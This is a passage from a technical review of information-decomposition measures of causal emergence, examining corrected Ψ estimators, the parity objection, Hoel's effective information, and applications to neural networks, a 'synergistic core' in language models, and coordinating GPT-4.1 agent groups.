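The rigid flock shows how redundancy can hide emergence, and the problem grows with the number of parts. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the overcounted information back in stages. For n parts, the first stage is

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (the redundancy that all n parts share about V′).

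In the example with the shared bit, the correction adds 2 × 1 to −1 and gives 1, the correct answer. Later stages adjust for information shared by smaller groups. Sas and colleagues used MMI as the redundancy function and applied the correction to the same flocking model and to six recordings of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a shallow tank.

| Group | Ψ | Ψ after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
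| Flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Flock, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Flock, strong avoidance | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Fish schools, average | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The full correction reverses the earlier result for the flock. Emergence is now highest in the rigid flock and falls steadily as avoidance increases. Sas and colleagues call this unexpected and want to test more settings before drawing a firm conclusion. The reversal is also hard to reconcile with their finding that the later stages contribute almost nothing, because it requires those stages to add at least 0.1 more to the rigid flock than to the moderate one.

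A simplification helps to explain the result. Under MMI, the fully corrected test reduces to

I(V;V′) − the maximum over i of I(Xi;V′).

The formula tests only whether the feature predicts its own future better than the best single part does. The centre of a rigid flock is very predictable, and the formula subtracts one boid's contribution instead of ten.

The corrected Ψ is more sensitive, but it requires a redundancy function, which the original did not. MMI treats equal amounts of information as the same information. Suppose ten unconnected bits each keep their value, and V is the list of all ten. V predicts ten bits of its own future and each part predicts one, so the original Ψ is 0. MMI counts the ten parts as supplying the same bit, which adds nine bits and gives a corrected Ψ of 9. A function that finds no redundancy between independent sources would add nothing.

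Sas and colleagues prove that a positive corrected value is still sufficient for emergence, but their proof assumes the chosen redundancy function. With MMI, a positive value shows synergy as MMI defines it, and MMI assigns the most redundancy that non-negative atoms allow, and therefore also the most synergy. For the fish, the correction implies that even the least informative fish supplied about 0.11 units of information about the school's centre, and that MMI counted this as common to all ten. Fish in a school move alike, so much of this information probably was common, but the figure of 0.98 depends on counting all of it as common. Repeating the analysis with another redundancy function would test that assumption.

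### Emergence without interaction

The original Ψ has a different problem, which Rosas and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose two independent fair bits each keep their value, like two coins left untouched on a table, and V is their parity. The parity never changes, so I(V;V′) is one bit. Neither bit alone gives any information about the parity, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The parity gives no information about either bit, so Γ = 0. The tests therefore classify the parity as causally emergent and causally decoupled, even though the bits do not interact and their ΦR is 0.

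The test works correctly here, because the conditions behind it lead to the same result. In an appendix, Rosas and colleagues list the properties that a PID must have for their theory to apply. One is that synergy is never less than the whole's information minus the sum of the parts' information, which gives at least one bit of synergy about the next parity. Another is that processing a target cannot increase the synergy about it. Since the next parity is computed from the next state, there must also be at least one bit of synergy about the next state.

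The PID equations for this system make redundancy equal to synergy, so the two independent bits must also have one bit of redundancy about their joint future, which violates the independent identity property. Rosas and colleagues describe Ψ as valid for any PID that meets their conditions, but those conditions exclude every function designed to give independent sources no redundancy.

Different methods divide the same system in incompatible ways:

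| Method | Total synergy (bits) | Downward causation | Causal decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| CCS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.830 | −0.415 |
| Synergistic channels | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The synergistic channels method, from the 2020 paper, searches for the most predictive feature that is independent of each individual part, which for these two bits is their parity. The values for shared exclusions come from *Decomposing past and future* (Varley, 2023), which analysed an equivalent system of two unconnected bits that flip at every step. Varley was testing a redundancy function and did not raise the objection about parity, but the results show that even the sign of causal decoupling depends on the choice of redundancy function.

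Rosas and colleagues state that MMI meets all their conditions, but one of these requires downward causation to be zero in this system, and MMI makes it −1. MMI also gives the parity no unique information, because it treats the parity's one bit about the next state as the same bit that X1 provides. Under MMI, a feature of this pair is emergent only if it carries more than one bit about the next state. The number of ones carries 1.5 bits, but the parity carries only one, so a positive Ψ here does not establish that the tested feature is emergent.

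The best reply is that the theory concerns prediction relative to single parts and makes no claim about interaction. One can predict the parity by tracking it, but not by watching only one coin. The theory's result also depends on how one divides the system into parts. If one describes the coins by the value of the first and the parity of both, the parity becomes a part and Ψ falls to 0. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) argues that a theory about wholes and parts ought to behave this way.

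The reply is consistent, but it means that a positive Ψ can show less about real data. An ordinary average can cause the same problem as parity. For example, V could be the average of 64 unconnected Gaussian signals, each with a correlation of 0.95 between one time step and the next. V has the same correlation between time steps, so it carries 1.68 bits of information about its own next value. Each signal has a correlation of only 0.95/√64, or about 0.12, with the next value of V, so it carries about 0.01 bits about that value. These amounts add up to 0.66 bits across the 64 signals. Ψ is therefore 1.02 bits, and Γ is 0.01 bits.

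The macaque recordings also had a large Ψ and a very small Γ. The example doesn't explain that result, because real electrode signals overlap, which lowers Ψ, and the decoder did more than average them. But it shows that the result is not evidence of interaction between brain areas. To get such evidence, researchers would need to compare Ψ with its value in a simulated system whose parts have the same individual dynamics but no connections.

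### What "causal" means

When the data come from passive recordings, "causal" follows the economist Clive Granger's definition, in which one variable causes another if it helps to predict it. Mediano and colleagues point out that this definition agrees with the stronger one, based on interventions, when the data include every relevant variable.

The two senses can give opposite results when a variable is not measured. Suppose a hidden coin keeps its value, and at every step two visible bits take random values that agree if the coin shows heads and differ if it shows tails. A recording of the visible bits would look exactly like one from the parity-preserving system, with Ψ = 1 and Γ = 0. But changing the visible parity would not affect the next parity, which depends only on the hidden coin. The macaque data could have this problem, because 64 electrodes miss most of the brain's activity.

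Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi published an earlier theory of causal emergence in 2013, based on interventions. Their measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's present and next states when an experimenter sets every present state equally often. They then group the states into a coarser description and recalculate effective information, setting each group equally often. Causal emergence occurs when the coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one.

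For example, suppose that two bits stay at 11 once they reach it, and that from any other state they move to 00, 01 or 10 with equal chance. The effective information of the four states is 0.811 bits. Grouping them into "both 1" and "not both 1" gives two groups that never change, and an effective information of one bit. The increase comes from the change of weights, since the state 11 now receives half of the interventions instead of a quarter. With unchanged weights, a coarse description can never carry more information than the detailed one. The two theories agree about this system but not about two others:

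| System | Feature | Ψ | Effective information, all states | Effective information, feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 is permanent | Both bits are 1 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 1 |
| Parity-preserving | Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two unconnected persistent bits | Parity | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All three features pass Rosas and colleagues' test for emergence, but only the first is emergent in Hoel's sense. Rosas and colleagues test whether a feature predicts more than individual parts do, whereas Hoel tests whether a coarser description has stronger causal relations than a detailed one. Even the parity-preserving system, their standard example of decoupling, fails Hoel's test, because describing it by its parity gains nothing over describing all its states.

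Rosas and colleagues object that Hoel's approach gives weight to states a system may never visit and requires exact knowledge of how every state leads to the next, which is rarely available. In *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) address the second problem by training a model on recorded data and intervening on the model. They define synergy as the effective information of the whole minus that of each part about the whole next state. This synergy is one bit for the parity-preserving system and zero for the two persistent bits, so the definition avoids the parity objection.

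Their formula assumes that sources have no redundancy about any target when an experimenter sets them independently, a stronger requirement than independent identity. The formula also gives zero for two bits that swap values, so it measures joint influence but misses simple transfer. Intervening on a trained model shows what the model has learned, which may differ from what causes what in the real system. If a hidden coin drove the recorded data, a model trained on the visible bits would learn that their parity causes their later parity, and intervening on the model would appear to confirm this.

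## ΦID applied to neural networks and language models

Synergy is easier to study in artificial neural networks than in brains. Researchers can record every unit, so no variable has to go unmeasured, and they can disable or retrain chosen units to see what changes.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, studied small networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. They used PID, with pairs of neurons in one layer as the sources and the state of the next layer as the target. Some networks learned to copy one of two input bits, and others learned XOR, which requires both. After training, the team removed neurons from each layer, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic first did more damage, especially to the XOR networks. Dropout, a training technique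 that switches off random neurons at each step, raised redundancy and made the networks more tolerant of losing neurons with little synergy. Synergy also increased when networks learned several different tasks.

### The synergistic core

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, January 2026) applied ΦID to language models. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately.

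The method follows an earlier brain study, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, which Luppi, Mediano and colleagues published in 2022. That study associated redundancy with sensory and movement areas, and synergy with networks involved in complex thought. For language models, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that range from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue. Each answer is 100 tokens long, and each token counts as one time step.
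2. At every token, the researchers record the L2 norm of each head's output. The output is a list of numbers, and its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. For every pair of heads, they calculate persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) and persistent redundancy (Red→Red), and average each over the prompts.
4. They average each head's values over all its pairs and, as in the study of the synergistic workspace, subtract its redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

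Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues analysed models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families this way. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, which sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks called experts, they treated the experts as the parts. In all these models, the middle layers, which the team calls the synergistic core, ranked highest on synergy relative to redundancy, while the early and late layers ranked lowest. In Pythia-1B, a model whose developers released snapshots throughout its training, the pattern was absent at first and formed gradually.

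The team also treated the pairwise values as connections in two networks. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, with shorter paths between its parts, and the redundancy network divided more clearly into modules. The brain study had found the same difference.

### Damaging and retraining the core

To test whether the core affects behaviour, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads or experts in order of synergy rank and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They gave the altered model text written by the intact model, so that early errors could not accumulate. Switching off the most synergistic parts first changed the probabilities more than switching off parts in random order.

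A second test used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Random noise lowered accuracy most when added to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, less when added to a random set of heads, and least when added to the redundant heads.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, changing only half of its heads. They trained the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs of each. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest MATH scores. The difference in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, was about 1.4 against the random half and 5.0 against the redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the three versions did not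 differ significantly.

With only five runs, a g of 1.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 2.8, so the advantage over random heads is only just distinguishable from chance. The evidence for an advantage over redundant heads is much stronger. The team also scored each run by its best result among six checkpoints, which inflates the scores and favours any version whose accuracy fluctuates more between checkpoints. Comparing the runs at the final checkpoint would avoid this.

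Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the two training methods differ because reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation. But reinforcement learning used the MATH training problems, while supervised fine-tuning used a different collection, OpenMathInstruct-2, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

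A larger problem is that synergy varies with layer depth in these models. The synergistic half comes disproportionately from the middle layers and the redundant half from the early and late ones. The results might therefore show only that training the middle layers helps a model more, and damaging them harms it more, than doing the same to other layers. Earlier research doesn't settle whether this is likely. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite some studies in which models lost little performance when researchers removed middle layers, and others that found those layers essential for harder tasks.

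They describe no control that matched heads by layer. Proca and colleagues had one in their small networks, because they removed neurons by synergy rank within each layer. The equivalent for a language model would be to train the more synergistic half of the heads in every layer and compare the result with training the less synergistic half. Without that comparison, the experiments show that the ranking identifies important heads, but not that synergy makes them important.

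### What the ranking measures

The L2 norm reduces a head's output to one number and discards its direction. The outputs (3, 4) and (−5, 0) both have a norm of 5, but they would affect the rest of the model very differently. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that they left out the MLPs, which contain a large share of a model's parameters. Their analysis covers only pairs of heads, so it would miss synergy that requires three or more.

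Subtracting one rank from another guarantees that some heads in any model will score as relatively synergistic. The published curves also rescale each model's scores to the same range, so they show where relative synergy peaks but not how much synergy a model has.

Whether the measured synergy reflects integration is less clear. As with the two unchanging coins, MMI assigns persistent synergy to independent parts that predict their own futures. Suppose the norms of two heads are independent Gaussian signals, each with a correlation of 0.9 between one token and the next. Each signal gives 1.20 bits about its own next value, so MMI assigns the pair 2.40 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. With a correlation of 0.5, the synergy is 0.42 bits. A head whose norm changes slowly and independently of the others would therefore rank near the top without integrating anything.

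Slow signals are plausible in a language model. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a long text averages almost the same set of vectors at every new token, so its output changes little. The Pythia result shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern, but it doesn't exclude slow signals as the explanation, because training also changes how quickly each head's output varies.

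It is unclear which redundancy function the study used. Its methods section defines redundancy with I_min, Williams and Beer's original function, but also reports using Mediano and colleagues' code. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, state that the function was MMI, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. MMI is also the default in the Python documentation for the code, Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*. The choice doesn't affect the coin example, because I_min also gives two independent persistent bits one bit of redundancy about their joint future, and therefore two bits of persistent synergy.

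A simple baseline would show how much of the core comes from slow signals. Researchers could pair one head's signal from one prompt with another head's signal from a different prompt. The two heads cannot interact across separate answers, so any synergy must come from their individual dynamics or from trends common to all answers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe no such baseline, although Riedl and Rosas wrote in later guidelines that this kind of analysis needs one.

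Differences in total information can also distort comparisons between layers. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem for PID in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*. They kept the relationship between two sources and a target fixed and added noise to the target. Under MMI, the system went from having more synergy than redundancy to the reverse. Dividing each atom by the total information did not prevent this, because the atoms don't grow in proportion to the total. Middle-layer heads could therefore rank as more synergistic simply because their signals are more predictable. Liardi and colleagues propose comparing each atom with its values in random systems that carry the same total information.

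These doubts also affect the comparison with the brain. Both studies applied the same kind of measure to pairs of signals, so a bias towards slow, independent signals could produce a similar map in each.

### Learning emergent features

The language model study looks for synergy between fixed parts, whereas another line of work trains a network to find an emergent feature. *Learning Causally Emergent Representations* (Kaplanis, Mediano and Rosas, 2023) introduced this approach, and *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data* (McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2024) developed it. One network computes a feature V from the state of the system, while others estimate the mutual information terms in Ψ. Training adjusts the first network to maximize Ψ.

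McSharry and colleagues tested this on strings of random bits with two regularities. From one step to the next, the parity of all but the last bit stayed the same 99% of the time, and so did the last bit. A network trained to maximise Ψ learned the parity. A network trained only to predict its own feature's future learned the last bit, which is easier to find.

The team then trained a second network to find an emergent feature independent of the first. The network learned a feature the researchers had not planned, the XOR of the parity and the last bit. This feature meets the definition of emergence, but it combines two quantities that persist separately, much like the parity of the two coins. Maximising Ψ can therefore lead a network to features that reveal no additional interaction.

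Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, used Ψ to track learning rather than direct it. Their network, which had 500 neurons with fixed connections followed by a narrow trainable layer, learned to predict the next step of several simulated dynamical systems. To calculate Ψ, they used a three-dimensional summary of the narrow layer as V and the 500 neurons as the parts. During training, Ψ fell and then rose to its maximum, while prediction error fell steadily. Networks predicted better, including on systems absent from training, when V predicted its own future well and, for a given level of self-prediction, when single neurons predicted V poorly.

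Rajpal and Goodman connect the turning point with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later learns to generalise. Riedl and Rosas independently conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. The rise in Ψ fits this idea but is weak evidence for it. With 500 overlapping parts, Ψ can be negative throughout, and it can rise without any increase in synergy because the neurons share less information about V. Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether generalisation requires emergence.

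### Groups of language-model agents

The parts of a system can also be whole language models. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded when the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or each other's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so a group does better when its members take different roles.

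Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Success rates did not differ significantly across the conditions.

The analysis used PID and Ψ, not the full ΦID. For Ψ, the feature V was the group's error, meaning its total minus the target. Riedl also measured how much three agents together predicted about the next error. The table gives the p-values for tests of whether each quantity was above zero after correction for estimation bias:

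| Condition | Ψ | Information from three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.974 |
| Personas | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.846 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.02 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The evidence for a positive Ψ was weakest in the third condition, where the agents' guesses were most informative about the group's next error. This is understandable because Ψ subtracts shared information more than once. Three agents together predicted the error no better than the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes the coordination to alignment between pairs.

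The evidence for emergence comes from a test combining all groups, which was highly significant. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05 for Ψ, less than the 5% expected by chance. Both results are possible if many groups had moderately low p-values, but that would indicate a weak general tendency without identifying particular groups as emergent. The group error is also a sum over agents, and a sum or average of unconnected signals can have a positive Ψ. To address this, Riedl compared the groups with shuffled data, including a version that kept each agent's own dynamics but disrupted the timing between agents.

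Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). In this model, each one-unit increase in redundancy multiplies the effect of synergy on the odds of success by e^0.24, or about 1.27. Riedl interprets this as showing that agents need both a common goal and complementary roles, but cautions that synergy and redundancy often develop alongside good performance, which makes it hard to tell what causes what. A separate analysis of whether the third condition improved success by raising synergy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

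The main redundancy function was I_min, with MMI as a check. Riedl describes MMI as conservative about synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but a function that gives more redundancy also gives more synergy, as the corrected Ψ illustrated. The check is still useful, but agreement under MMI doesn't show that the synergy would still be found with a stricter test.

### Synergy as a criterion for emergence in AI

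Riedl and Rosas argued in October 2026 that researchers should call an AI system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome. They want to apply the same criterion to attention heads, groups of agents and human-AI teams, so that researchers can compare and dispute claims of emergence, which are now mostly informal.

Emergence in ΦID differs from the "emergent abilities" of language models, a term Jason Wei and colleagues popularised in 2022 for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. The scoring method can make such abilities seem to appear suddenly, even if the underlying skill improved gradually. For example, if only a fully correct ten-digit answer counts, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 0.1%, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores about 35%. Synergy concerns how the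 parts of one system relate to an outcome, so a model could have an emergent ability in Wei's sense without synergy, or have synergy at every size.

Riedl and Rosas add that their criterion doesn't depend on how one scores performance. This claim is too strong, because the score can be the outcome about which one measures synergy. Scoring only fully correct answers can then create synergy between components that work separately. Suppose two independent components each determine whether a different half of an answer is correct, and each half has a 50% chance of being correct. If the outcome is a list of which halves are correct, there is no synergy under a redundancy function that satisfies independent identity. If the outcome is whether the whole answer is correct, the components together give 0.811 bits about it and each alone gives 0.311. The synergy is then at least 0.189 bits under any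 redundancy function that is never negative.

The paper partly allows for this elsewhere. It says that the theory doesn't determine the parts, the outcome, the timescale or the redundancy function, and it asks researchers to justify each choice and test alternatives. Its guidelines recommend a second redundancy function, from a different family, that could disagree with the first. They also warn that synergy in observed behaviour doesn't by itself show that a mechanism combines the parts.

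### Synergy and consciousness in AI

None of these studies claims that language models are conscious. Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, because it also arises in simple systems, such as models of how behaviour spreads through a population. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare their core to brain regions that some researchers associate with a global workspace, and they note that loss of consciousness particularly affects regions with high synergy. But their conclusions are about intelligence, performance and learning.

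The language model study also differs from the anaesthesia studies in that it measured persistent synergy and redundancy, not ΦR. The anaesthesia researchers could also compare ΦR between states in which they had separate evidence of responsiveness, whereas the language model study had no corresponding evidence about consciousness to check its measurements against.
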